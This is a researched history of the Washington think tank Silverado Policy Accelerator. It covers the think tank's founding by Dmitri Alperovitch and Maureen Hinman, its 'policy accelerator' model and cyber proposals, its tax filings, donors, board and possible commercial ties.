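# Silverado Policy Accelerator: Founding and Organizational History

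## What is Silverado, and how was it founded?

Silverado Policy Accelerator is a small think tank in Washington, D.C. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, and Maureen Hinman, a former US trade official, set it up in 2020 and launched it publicly in February 2021. "Policy accelerator" is their term for picking policy ideas that could pass soon and working out the details needed to enact them. On its website, Silverado now sorts its work into four "pillars": national security, trade and industrial security, energy and resource security, and cybersecurity and AI. Sarah Stewart, its first executive director, runs it as chief executive. By late 2026 its online catalogue, *Reports and Analysis*, held 105 publications. One is a tracker, dated 18 November 2026, of trade agreements and other documents on critical minerals, which are minerals, such as rare earths,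 that are important to industry or defense and whose supply is at risk.

### Alperovitch before Silverado

Alperovitch investigated hackers before he turned to policy. A native of Moscow, he left Russia with his family in 1994, earned two degrees at Georgia Tech, and by the end of the 2000s was vice president of threat research at the antivirus company McAfee. There he investigated three espionage campaigns that were linked to China. Operation Aurora, which became public in January 2010, hit Google and about two dozen other companies. Night Dragon targeted Western oil and gas firms. Shady RAT, on which he published a report in August 2011, affected at least 72 organizations, including the United Nations. In a March 2021 interview with the cybersecurity news site The Record, *CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch on his new policy accelerator*, he recalled being amazed that nobody else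 in the industry seemed interested in identifying these groups or willing to talk about them publicly.

In response, Alperovitch founded CrowdStrike in 2011 with George Kurtz and Gregg Marston. He became its chief technology officer and designed the architecture of Falcon, its main product, according to *CrowdStrike Co-Founder Dmitri Alperovitch Leaves To Launch Nonprofit*, a report in the trade magazine CRN. The company became famous outside its industry in 2016, when it attributed the breach of the Democratic National Committee to two Russian hacking groups, Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear. According to Vavra's *CrowdStrike's co-founder steps down to launch nonprofit*, Donald Trump accused CrowdStrike of helping to cover up the truth about the breach, a theory since debunked. Trump had also falsely claimed that the firm was Ukrainian, and he mentioned the company in the July 2019 phone call with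 Volodymyr Zelensky that became central to his impeachment.

On 19 February 2020, CrowdStrike (2020) named a new chief technology officer and said only that Alperovitch had "transitioned out of the company". On social media the same day, Alperovitch said he had left "to launch a non-partisan, non-profit policy accelerator", as quoted in Kovacs's *CrowdStrike Co-Founder and CTO Steps Down to Launch Nonprofit Policy Accelerator*, and that he wanted to bring "a venture approach" to problems of cybersecurity, national security and foreign policy. A CrowdStrike spokesperson told CRN that the decision was personal and unrelated to the coming presidential election. A company would probably say that in any case, but Alperovitch announced the project the same day, and a legal entity for it existed within three months, which fits the explanation.

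### His reasons for leaving

Alperovitch has given two reasons for starting a nonprofit, one of which concerns the limits of what a company can do. In *Homeland Cybersecurity*, his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Alperovitch (2021) said that his years at CrowdStrike had shown him that cybersecurity was part of a wider struggle between the United States and its rivals, and that this had prompted him to leave. He had been making a version of this point for almost five years, saying in effect that America's problem was China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, not cyber. If that is right, a security firm can do only part of the job. It can find an intruder on a client's network and name the government responsible, but it cannot impose sanctions or write law.

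The testimony contains an example of the gap. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems through SolarWinds, a supplier of network-management software. The disclosure exposed a spying operation that had compromised many other organizations. FireEye had no legal duty to disclose the breach, and Alperovitch argued that if it hadn't, the public and the government might not have learned of the operation for many more months. Congress could solve this problem, which no vendor could fix with a better product, by requiring companies to report such breaches.

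His other reason was frustration with think tanks. When he left CrowdStrike, he was a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a large think tank in Washington. He complained to The Record that think tanks employ "amazing people with great ideas", but almost nobody reads their reports, which end up "collecting dust". He thought the cause was largely structural, and suggested that some institutions avoid the fine detail of policy because they fear for their nonprofit status, and others because of who funds them.

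He gave no figures to support these claims, and he was arguing for his own venture. He also conceded that some organizations already did the detailed work he had in mind. But the fear about nonprofit status has a basis in US tax law. Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) organizations, which are tax-exempt charities whose donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, these charities may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates for office. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, is also tax-exempt and may lobby without those limits, but its donors cannot take the charitable deduction. A charity that helps draft a bill and then presses Congress to pass it therefore uses up some of its limited lobbying allowance.

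The interviewer asked whether Silverado would have to be careful about this too. Alperovitch replied that its work was bipartisan, and that other think tanks feared looking too involved in legislative language. This does not fully answer the question, because the limit on a charity's lobbying applies to bipartisan bills as well as partisan ones. He could have given a better answer by pointing out that Silverado's founders had created one organization of each kind.

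### "CrowdStrike 2.0" and a road in Napa

In the same interview, Alperovitch said that "in some ways" he thought of Silverado as "CrowdStrike 2.0", meaning that it continued the same project by other means. He had started CrowdStrike to fight state-backed hacking with technology and intelligence, and to expose the governments responsible. By 2021 he judged that this had largely worked, at least in changing how people talked about the problem. Other firms now did the same tracking, and the US government, once reticent, was indicting foreign hackers almost daily, as he put it. He thought the rest of the problem was for government to address, and he had long hoped to work on that part from a nonprofit.

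The name comes from the Silverado Trail, a road through California's Napa Valley wine country and one of his favorite places. He planned to hold an annual event there once the pandemic allowed, because he thought few people would turn down an invitation to Napa. He told The Record that wine brings people together better than anything else, and that growing it is like growing policy ideas, which also need cultivation and protection before they produce anything. Silverado's first private events were online, so the staff shipped wine to the guests and began with a tasting. Its outside advisers first met closer to home, at a resort in Middleburg, Virginia.

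The two people who built Silverado with Alperovitch had spent their careers on trade, so "CrowdStrike 2.0" describes the organization poorly, though it describes his own motives well enough.

### Hinman and Stewart

Hinman started out as a trade policy consultant. The introduction to her Columbia Energy Exchange podcast interview, *Tensions Rise in Global Trade*, names the firm as Nathan Associates. She then joined the US Department of Commerce, where she became the senior trade specialist for environmental technology, a field that includes water treatment. While there, she told Water Online in *Exporting America's Water Expertise* that her agency's job was to promote American industries and exports abroad and to enforce trade agreements.

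Hinman's last government post was at the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements. Her title was director for environment and natural resources. She led negotiations there on environmental goods and services and on the conservation of natural resources, according to her official biography, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Maureen Hinman*. She went directly from USTR to co-founding Silverado.

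Sarah Stewart worked in the same part of USTR. She began as a trade lawyer at the Law Offices of Stewart and Stewart, where for more than five years she represented American manufacturers and workers, mainly in steel. After working at an international nonprofit, she spent 2013 to 2018 at USTR and rose to deputy assistant trade representative for environment and natural resources. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator's biography, *Sarah Stewart*, she led the talks on the environment chapters of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA, and of a proposed treaty with the European Union. She then ran Amazon's public policy work on US trade and export controls before leaving for Silverado.

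In February 2020 Alperovitch promised a nonprofit for cybersecurity, national security and foreign policy, and he named the same three subjects to Congress a year later. When Silverado opened two weeks after that testimony, its three areas were cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, and a mix of economic and ecological questions labeled "Eco²Sec". Given their backgrounds, Hinman and Stewart most likely brought in the trade and environmental work. Alperovitch may also have trimmed his description for Congress because he was addressing a committee on homeland security.

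### From departure to launch

The earliest legal record of Silverado after Alperovitch's departure is the 501(c)(4)'s initial tax return, whose contents appear on a nonprofit-data site as Siviq's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund*. The return covers a period beginning on 18 May 2020. A new organization's first tax year normally begins on the day it legally comes into existence, so the fund was almost certainly formed that day. It was a shell at that stage, with $100 at the end of the year. The return lists two directors, Alperovitch, who was also president, and Sarah Stewart, but Alperovitch signed it only in September 2021, so Stewart may have joined some time after May 2020. The founders also changed the fund's name between registering it and filing the return, so the May date shows that they had an organization but not that they were already calling it Silverado.

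Alperovitch was using the title of chairman in public by October 2020, four months before Silverado's launch. Milken Institute's *Meeting the Moment* (2020), the program for the California think tank's online annual conference that month, lists him as "Chairman, Silverado Policy Accelerator". He appeared on a panel about national security with Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security, and the congressman Seth Moulton. The event page, Milken Institute's *National Security* (2020), gives the date as 15 October.

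He was also using it before the charity had its tax status. A directory of nonprofits, Holdings' *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc*, dates the Internal Revenue Service's 501(c)(3) ruling to November 2020. That is when the IRS recognized the charity, so the founders must have incorporated and applied earlier.

On 10 February 2021, Alperovitch testified to the House committee as Silverado's executive chairman and said the official launch would come "next week". It came a week later than that, on 24 February. Terence Stewart, who writes a trade blog and was one of Silverado's thirty strategic advisers, announced it that day in a post titled *Launch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator* (Stewart, 2021). He quoted the mission statement from the new website, under which Silverado would seek American prosperity and global competitiveness by "accelerating bipartisan economic, strategic, and technological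 policy solutions". The mission statement still includes those words.

In a letter to supporters dated 23 February 2022, the founders called that day the first anniversary of Silverado's public launch (Silverado Policy Accelerator, 2022), which puts the launch one day earlier than the blog post does. The blog post is slightly better evidence because its author was writing at the time, and an anniversary letter can easily go out a day early. But he may have reported the launch a day late.

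Sources give different years mostly because some refer to Silverado Policy Accelerator's founding and others to its launch. A Silverado notice about new advisers mentions its "founding in 2020", while its website says it launched in February 2021. Both dates are correct. Alperovitch and Hinman confused the two events only in the anniversary letter, where they wrote that they had "founded" Silverado one year earlier. That cannot be right if one of its legal entities dates from May 2020 and its chairman was using the title that October.

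Some biographical accounts date the launch to March 2021, which is too late. In an interview The Record published on 19 March, Alperovitch said he had launched Silverado "less than a month ago", which fits 23 or 24 February. The March date probably came from press coverage like that interview.

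## What was a "policy accelerator" meant to do, and what did it do first?

The term "accelerator" comes from the technology business, where it means a program that helps young companies grow quickly. Alperovitch told The Record that Silverado was "a venture capital approach for policy ideas". The comparison is loose, because venture capitalists invest in companies in return for a share of them. When the interviewer asked what kinds of ideas Silverado hoped to fund, Alperovitch talked about finding good ideas and working out their details, and did not mention money.

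### Cultivate, incubate, accelerate

Silverado Policy Accelerator's *What is a Policy Accelerator?* (2021), published a week after the launch, explained the model. To find ideas, which it called cultivating them, Silverado would bring lawmakers, policy experts and people from industry to roundtables, encourage them to disagree, and look for points on which they still agreed. Anyone could also send in a paper, and the staff planned an Ideas Competition in which they would pose a policy problem, pick the best answer and help the winner get it adopted.

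The Strategic Council, Silverado's panel of outside advisers, would incubate each proposal by examining it from different political and professional points of view and looking for weaknesses. To accelerate a proposal, Silverado would write a step-by-step plan for getting it adopted through a statute, a regulation or a decision by a single agency, find allies who wanted the same result, and carry out the plan. This could be a brief effort or a campaign lasting years.

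Conventional think tanks also hold roundtables and ask experts to review drafts, so the claim to novelty depends on the accelerating stage. Alperovitch told The Record that this work involves determining who in the government should act and with what authority, whether the idea needs a law or the president could do it by executive order, and whether anyone else has to be involved. It also involves working out who would stand in the way and how the idea's backers could get around the objections. He said that the person who had the idea is very rarely the one who does this work.

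By 2026 Silverado Policy Accelerator had replaced the three stages on its website with four steps in "a continuous loop": research, new policy thinking, convening people to build consensus, and implementation. The last step is much the same as before. But in 2021 Silverado began by looking for other people's ideas, partly through roundtables, while in the 2026 version it begins with research and holds meetings later, to build support for a position it has largely formed. The four steps do not include ideas from the public or vetting by the Strategic Council. This is closer to an ordinary think tank, and it fits poorly with the founders' original diagnosis that Washington had plenty of good ideas and too few plans for carrying them out.

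The Ideas Competition probably never took place. On 1 March 2021 the staff promised the first one "in the coming months", but later that month Alperovitch said only that Silverado was considering it. The founders left it out of the highlights in their anniversary letter of February 2022. It is also absent from Silverado Policy Accelerator's *From Ideas to Implementation*, the 2025 version of its web page on ideas.

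### Ideas with momentum

Alperovitch would take up an idea only if it already had some political momentum. He explained this with the term "Overton window", which usually means the range of policies that the political mainstream finds acceptable at a given time. He used it more narrowly, to mean the period in which a particular idea can move forward. He did not want to "tilt at windmills" by pursuing ideas outside the window, even excellent ones. An idea inside it might need help within weeks, because Congress was about to pass a bill or the president was about to sign an order.

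That rule is sensible for a small organization but hard to combine with the rest of the model, because nobody can hold roundtables, consult thirty advisers and build a coalition in a few weeks. Silverado would often have to start from somebody else's bill and try to improve it. Alperovitch did say that it would help shape policymakers' own initiatives as well as promote new ones.

The rule also conflicts with Silverado's description of a good idea. Its page on ideas lists eight tests, including whether an idea is "creative or unconventional" and whether it can draw support from across the political spectrum. Some ideas pass both tests, but Congress is rarely ready to enact such ideas within weeks.

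### The three pillars

Silverado launched with three pillars. Cybersecurity covered deterring attacks, defending against them and protecting intellectual property. Trade and industrial security covered supply chains, American workers and fair trading practices. Eco²Sec covered the overlap between economic and environmental policy, especially climate policy. The website, as Stewart quoted it on launch day, called this "the nexus of economic and ecological risk and opportunity". The Record's transcript mistakenly gives the name as "ECOSOC", the usual abbreviation for the unrelated United Nations Economic and Social Council.

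Alperovitch argued that cybersecurity, trade and the environment belonged together because the United States faced China and Russia in all three. He also thought all three had momentum. The SolarWinds hack and a wave of attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers had made Congress eager to pass cybersecurity legislation, and the Biden administration was preparing executive orders on trade and the environment.

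### What became of the cyber proposals

The cyber agenda is the easiest to trace from proposal to result, because Alperovitch presented it to the House Committee on Homeland Security two weeks before the launch. He said his five recommendations built on the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to propose a national cyber strategy.

Alperovitch wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to become the civilian government's chief information security officer, the office that runs its defenses. Most of the 137 executive agencies, he testified, lacked the staff and knowledge to protect themselves. CISA could advise them and sometimes give them orders, but it had no operational role. Congress had just allowed it to hunt for intruders on agencies' networks without the agencies' permission. Alperovitch asked for money to build a round-the-clock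 center for that work, and for incentives to make agencies hand their security over to CISA. He told The Record that people who argued the National Security Agency was far more capable were right, but that CISA would never become capable if nobody gave it a mission.

The government made part of the change Silverado wanted. In January 2022 Robert Silvers, the under secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security, said at an online Silverado event that CISA was using its new hunting authority and installing detection software across federal agencies (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Transcript*, 2022). But Silverado was still asking for the full change that month, and CISA has since been poorly equipped to take on more. It has had no permanent director since January 2025 (Rosenzweig, *Quo iisti CSRB?*, 2026), and it still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026 (Geller,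 *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026).

Alperovitch's cryptocurrency proposal targeted ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Criminals cannot give a victim their bank details without identifying themselves, so they ask for Bitcoin. Banks must already find out who is behind large transfers, and Alperovitch wanted the same "know your customer" checks for cryptocurrency, citing the $10,000 threshold for bank transfers as a comparison. The interviewer objected that exchanges in Russia or China could ignore an American rule. Alperovitch answered that the United States could use sanctions to cut any such exchange off from the global financial system. As he told the committee, the Treasury Department had already published a proposal for such checks in December 2020. In January 2022 Silverado was still advocating for them, this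 time by asking for authority to sanction foreign exchanges that did not comply.

Mandatory breach reporting had the most momentum of the three, although Alperovitch said it probably would not top his own list. "But the window is open," he told The Record. State breach laws mostly cover stolen personal data, and the SolarWinds hackers took almost none. Alperovitch argued that knowing how attackers got in was more useful than knowing what they took. He wanted major companies, such as those running critical infrastructure, to give CISA the technical traces of an intrusion whether or not the hackers had taken personal data.

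In 2022, Congress passed a law much like this, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Lawmakers had earlier left it out of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Event Recap* (2022). The law will require the companies it covers to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

Those duties are not yet in force, because CISA first has to issue a detailed rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. That version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so a company in FireEye's position would still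 have no duty to do so, almost six years after FireEye's disclosure.

The other two recommendations were more technical. One would have made agencies measure how quickly they detect, investigate and fix intrusions. Alperovitch's own targets, from the private sector, were one minute to detect an intrusion, ten minutes to investigate it and an hour to fix it. The other would have made suppliers of high-risk software undergo independent security audits every year. Silverado asked for the speed measurements again in January 2022, but the audits were not among the six proposals it put forward then.

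### The board that Alperovitch ruled out

The Record also asked for an example of a good idea that was unlikely to be adopted. Alperovitch chose a cyber version of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. He saw no political will to create a new bureaucracy when the US Chamber of Commerce and others cared far more about companies' liability for breaches. He said that crash investigators usually arrive when people have died and nobody questions the need for them, but a company that has been breached may want to keep the details confidential. Silverado would not pursue the idea, "at least at the moment".

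On 12 May 2021, less than eight weeks after that interview appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that required such a board. The Department of Homeland Security announced the fifteen-member Cyber Safety Review Board on 3 February 2022, with Silvers as its chair, according to Burr & Forman's *Creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). Silverado announced the same day that Alperovitch was a member, in *Silverado's Dmitri Alperovitch appointed to DHS's new Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022).

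His own questions could have prevented this mistake. He had asked of every idea whether it needed a law or only an executive order, and who would object. The administration created the board by executive order, so Congress did not have to vote. The board had no subpoena power and relied on voluntary cooperation, so companies had less to fear from it. The obstacles he described were real, but they applied to a stronger board than the one Biden ordered.

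Later events partly vindicated him. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board completed three reviews. They covered the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group, and an intrusion by China-linked hackers into the email of senior US officials, which the board blamed on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked operation against US telecommunications networks. The department said it was cutting costs. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, has also complained that the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

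The board was quick to create and to empty because it rested on an executive order. Its seats were still empty in November 2026. By then, members of Congress had introduced two bills to create a successor, one of which would give it subpoena power, but both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bad forecast shows a weakness in the momentum rule, though one error does not refute the model. An organization that takes up only ideas that already have momentum will miss some that are about to gain it, and early, detailed work might have mattered most for those. For example, a stronger legal basis for the board would have been a natural project for Silverado in the spring of 2021.

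### Activity and influence

In their anniversary letter of February 2022, the founders of Silverado Policy Accelerator said they had assembled the Strategic Council and held its first meeting. They also listed a tabletop exercise on Russia and Ukraine, run with NBC News, in which participants talked through a simulated crisis. They had formed partnerships with the Washington International Trade Association, the Asia Society Policy Institute and the National Security Institute, and had testified, joined coalitions, published articles and given interviews. Much of this is easy to confirm, and it is a respectable first year for a small organization.

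In the letter, the founders also credit Silverado with "accelerating policy outcomes", but they name only the means, such as advocacy and testimony, and no outcomes. A year later, Silverado Policy Accelerator (2023) claimed to have "helped bolster U.S. semiconductor competitiveness", a claim too broad to check. This is a weakness by Silverado's own standard, because another of its eight tests is whether an idea's influence can be "observed and measured".

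Officials praised Silverado's work, but their remarks are not good evidence of its influence. At the January 2022 event, Silvers called its new proposals "absolutely terrific", but Alperovitch had introduced him as a "very good friend". John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, said he had read the proposals the night before and that the paper contained much of what his side already wanted to do. According to the committee's *Leading Cyber Experts Agree* (2021), Katko had made a stronger CISA central to his response to SolarWinds by the day Alperovitch first testified. Christopher Krebs, a former director of the agency, urged much the same thing at that hearing.

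The reporting law has too many possible causes to credit to one think tank. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to SolarWinds, the ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, and fears of cyberattacks connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If Silverado follows the momentum rule and backs only bills that already have a good chance, many of them will pass even if it contributes nothing, so a list of successes is weak evidence of its influence.

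Any influence Silverado had is more likely to show in the details of a bill than in whether it passed. To demonstrate that influence, someone would need a dated Silverado proposal for a specific provision, earlier drafts that lacked it, and a final text that included it. They would also have to rule out other groups that had proposed the same thing. An account from a congressional aide or official with no ties to Silverado would help a great deal. None of the 2021 cyber proposals has that kind of evidence.

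Alperovitch told The Record that he had been involved in a push with the Solarium Commission to let CISA hunt for threats on federal networks, which is his most specific claim to have helped change the law. But Congress granted that authority in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, before Silverado opened.

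## Who runs Silverado, and who pays for it?

The founders created two organizations, first a 501(c)(4) and then a 501(c)(3) charity, but only the charity seems to have done anything. It is a Delaware corporation with an office in Washington, and it now files its returns as Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc. For 2021, Intellispect, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, lists a "Silverado Policy Accelerator Charity Inc". The contributions listed there, $500,065, exactly match the 2021 figure in the charity's 2024 return, so this is the same organization. The founders may have added "Charity" to distinguish it from the 501(c)(4).

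### The Action Fund

The 501(c)(4), Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund, was not subject to the charity's lobbying limits, but in 2020 it spent nothing and had only $100. Alperovitch worked for it one hour a week and Sarah Stewart two, both without pay.

Siviq has no later detailed return for the fund. The fund may still have been active, because a nonprofit that normally takes in $50,000 or less a year may file a short electronic notice without accounts. But the charity received nothing from related organizations in 2021 or 2022, and in 2024 it reported that no related organization had paid its officers. It also reported that year that it still had a related entity, so the Action Fund probably still existed, though most likely it never became more than a shell.

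Silverado, a charity, spent $4,909 on lobbying in 2024, according to its tax return for that year as reproduced by Siviq. It could have spent $284,543 without owing tax on that spending. From 2021 to 2024 it spent $20,088 on lobbying in total, about 2% of its allowance for those years.

That is very little for an organization that set out to get ideas enacted, but the tax rules define lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence specific legislation. Urging an agency to adopt a regulation or the president to sign an order does not count, nor does testimony that a committee has requested in writing. Silverado could therefore do much of the work Alperovitch described without using its lobbying allowance. Its returns suggest that a charity can work on policy in considerable detail before it risks its nonprofit status.

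### Income and spending

The charity's revenue grew sixfold between 2021 and 2024, and its spending more than tripled.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Grants to others | Grants as share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $500,148 | $759,667 | $134,150 | 18% |
| 2022 | $1,385,788 | $1,454,143 | $138,860 | 10% |
| 2023 | $2,421,060 | $2,385,540 | $37,500 | 2% |
| 2024 | $3,121,842 | $2,690,862 | $152,509 | 6% |

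The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Intellispect, and those for 2023 and 2024 from Siviq. Grantable, a website for grant seekers, has the same totals for 2022 to 2024. All three sites draw on Silverado's own tax returns, so the matching totals show only that the sites copied correctly. Grantable's label for the return is misleading, because it names the form for private foundations and Silverado is a public charity. Silverado reported in its 2024 return that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its financial statements.

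The charity also filed a return for 2020, which the IRS received in September 2021, according to Cause IQ's *Silverado Policy Accelerator*. It raised $1,005,000 in 2020, before it had launched. It ended 2021 with $476,944 after a deficit of $259,519, so it must have started that year with about $736,000 and spent about $269,000 in 2020. The low revenue for 2021 therefore looks worse than it was, because Silverado was partly spending money it had raised the year before.

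The 2025 return is not yet on these sites. The IRS received the 2021 and 2022 returns each on 15 November of the following year, the last day of the usual extension. If Silverado kept to that schedule, it filed its 2025 return only a few weeks ago.

Much of the growth went into staff and meetings. By 2024, pay and benefits made up about half of spending. Conferences and meetings cost $438,297, up from $29,975 in 2021, and travel cost $143,524, up from $796, though the pandemic had kept the earlier figures down. Silverado assigned $1,138,708 of its 2024 spending to events, including its second annual summit, and $849,392 to research and writing. Its largest contractor, Lexstrat, received $192,000 for strategic communications.

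Its grants to other organizations have mattered less over time. In 2021, a $125,000 grant to the Asia Society for a program to support female trade negotiators in Southeast Asia made up about a sixth of Silverado's spending. The largest grant in 2024 was $100,000 to the Aspen Institute for a forum the following year. These grants paid for events and training at established institutions, whereas the "venture capital" Alperovitch had in mind was for people with untested policy ideas.

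At the end of 2024, the charity had no debts and $910,587 in the bank, enough for about four months of spending at that year's rate. With so little in reserve, Silverado depends on new gifts every year.

### The donors

The only funder named in public records is an intermediary, the American Endowment Foundation of Hudson, Ohio. Cause IQ lists a $1,380,000 grant from the foundation to Silverado. That amount equals the total contributions Silverado reported for 2022, so the foundation was almost certainly its only source of gifts that year.

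The American Endowment Foundation sponsors donor-advised funds. A donor gives money or shares to the sponsor, itself a charity, and takes the tax deduction immediately. The donor can later recommend grants to other charities, and the sponsor usually makes them. Because the sponsor legally owns the money, its public return names the recipient but not the person who recommended the grant. Since donors recommend the grants, the foundation is unlikely to have had its own agenda for Silverado. In a note to its 2024 return, reproduced by GrantWatch, it said it "does not monitor the use of grant funds".

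Nothing public shows whether the $1,380,000 came from one donor or several. The founders could have given it themselves, which would be legal and not unusual, or it could have come from someone with a financial interest in trade policy.

Cause IQ and Intellispect also list an earlier grant of $1,513,542 from the same foundation, about $8,500 more than all the contributions Silverado reported for 2020 and 2021 combined. The sponsor and Silverado may have recorded some of the money in different years, or the figure may be wrong. If it is roughly right, the foundation supplied nearly all the contributions Silverado received in its first three years.

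Silverado raised about $5.4 million across 2023 and 2024, nearly two-thirds of all the gifts it had received since 2020, but none of the funders can be identified. None of the 2024 money came from government grants. The law lets public charities withhold their donors' names, and the public version of Silverado's 2024 tax return has "restricted" where the names would be. On its website's main About page, Silverado mentions "partnering with industry" but does not say whether those partners pay. It lists no donors there and gives no policy on disclosing them.

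The 2025 return should show a little more about who funds Silverado. In its first five years, a charity does not have to calculate what share of its support comes from the general public, and 2024 was Silverado's fifth. A low percentage would mean that a few direct donors provide most of the money. A high percentage would not necessarily mean that support is broad, because grants from a donor-advised fund generally count in full as public support, even if one person recommended them all.

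### Founders, board and staff

Alperovitch and Hinman take no salary. The 2024 tax return lists each as "co-president and executive chairman", working fifteen hours a week. It also reports that they have "a family or business relationship", the form's standard wording, without specifying which. Outside Silverado, they and Johns Hopkins University announced a new research center, the Alperovitch Institute for Cybersecurity Studies, in October 2021, according to PRWeb (2021).

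Sarah Stewart runs the organization day to day. In 2021 she was executive director, treasurer and secretary, on a salary of $175,000. The 2022 tax return also lists her as chief executive. By 2024 she earned $225,000, and Debra Delay was both treasurer and chief operating officer.

In practice, the founders and their chief executive govern Silverado through a small board. In 2021 and 2022 its members were Alperovitch, Stewart and Jennifer Prescott, while Hinman was an officer without a seat. By 2024 Hinman had joined as the fourth member. Silverado counted three of the four as independent, but the tax form's test of independence is mainly about whether directors or their relatives receive money from the organization, so unpaid founders can pass it. Only Prescott was neither a founder nor an employee, and she spent about half an hour a week on board work.

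The charity had five employees in 2021, ten in 2022 and eleven in 2024. By March 2026, Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Team Members* listed fourteen people, including the founders, plus two student fellows. Job titles had become more specialized. Andrew Knipe, the director of research and analysis in 2024, had become director of minerals and metals research. Mahnaz Khan, formerly vice president for policy, now had "critical supply chains" in her title, and Mitch Semanik directed research on aerospace and transportation. The only person whose title mentioned cybersecurity was Jen Ayers, an adviser who was also chief operating officer of a private firm that the page does not name.

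### The Strategic Council

The Strategic Council advises Silverado but does not govern it, so its members have no legal responsibility for the organization's money or decisions. The council has grown from about 30 advisers at the launch to 55 in late 2026, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Strategic Council*. Seventeen joined in October 2025.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, and Malcolm Turnbull, a former prime minister of Australia, are Silverado's honorary chairs. In 2021 Alperovitch called them co-chairs and told The Record that he had chosen Turnbull partly because he wanted to work with allies rather than treat these problems as America's alone.

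When it announced the October 2025 members, Silverado Policy Accelerator (2025) called the council "a critical forum for testing ideas, refining strategy", and advancing its agenda and partnerships. So the council still had a vetting role on paper, although the four steps on Silverado's website don't include it. How often the council changes a proposal is unknown. It has 55 busy members, so it probably works more like a list of experts for the staff to call than a committee.

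The council's makeup supports Silverado's claim to be bipartisan. Jane Harman served nine terms in Congress as a Democrat, and Nadia Schadlow was a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. Council members also disagree about trade. Scott Paul heads the Alliance for American Manufacturing, which favors strong protection for domestic industry, while Wendy Cutler and Jennifer Hillman spent much of their careers negotiating and applying international trade rules.

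Two members, Jamieson Greer and Jonathan Ward, left to join the second Trump administration. Greer became the US Trade Representative in 2025, heading the agency where Hinman and Stewart had worked. Having a former adviser run the office that matters most to its trade work makes it easier for Silverado to get a hearing. But Greer was an experienced trade lawyer who had served in Trump's first administration, and his views on tariffs did not depend on Silverado.

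### Visiting Fellows and Hinman Fellows

Silverado has two fellowships, one for students and one for senior experts. The one for experts, the Visiting Fellows Program, takes people from government, industry, academia or other nonprofits. They work part-time for a year and may be paid or unpaid. Each fellow agrees on a work plan with Silverado's leaders and may write reports with the staff, advise on research methods or brief policymakers. Fellows can pursue their own research, but joint work comes first. Silverado may renew a fellowship, and considers whether the fellow's work fits its policy agenda and whether it has the money.

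The Catherine Hinman Memorial Fellowship brings graduate students to Washington to work full-time for eight to ten weeks in the summer. Undergraduates in the final year of a bachelor's degree that leads directly into a master's can also apply. Silverado Policy Accelerator pays each fellow $5,000, half at the start and half at the end, and covers housing and travel. It wants applicants with little or no experience of Washington and few contacts there, so the program is partly a way into the profession for people who could not afford an unpaid summer. Fellows complete a research project and present it to the staff. One fellow studied who owns the world's capacity to make rare-earth magnets. The 2027 group will be the fifth, and applications close on 9 January. Silverado's 2024 return lists $68,625 in "fellowship costs".

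### Does Silverado have a commercial stake?

In 2021 Alperovitch told The Record that Silverado had been warmly received in Congress and the administration partly because it was "a nonprofit that doesn't have a commercial stake". If policymakers trust Silverado more for this reason, it matters whether it has a commercial stake.

His statement was true of the organization itself when he made it and is nearly true now. A charity has no owners and cannot distribute profits. Silverado held no shares or other investments at the end of 2021 or 2022, and at the end of 2024 all its assets were in savings and temporary cash accounts. It has since begun to earn money from services, and in 2024 it received $56,175, about 2% of its revenue, for "policy consulting" from clients its tax return does not name.

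The people around Silverado have much more at stake. Alperovitch was "an active angel investor and board member" at several technology companies, according to the Milken Institute's *Dmitri Alperovitch*, a biography from around the time of the launch. The 2026 council roster lists Prescott, the only Silverado board member who was neither a founder nor an employee, as a director at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. Stewart worked for Amazon before joining Silverado. So two of the four board members in the latest return have worked for Amazon, which matters more than an adviser's job because the board controls the organization.

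Other advisers work for companies that Silverado's policies could help or hurt. Dereck Chapman is director of trade policy at Micron, which makes memory chips. Gregory Bowman is chief global policy officer of USA Rare Earth, and Matt Sloustcher runs corporate affairs at MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. Two advisers work for Google. Several of these people deal with governments and the public for their employers, so advising Silverado on policy is similar to their regular work.

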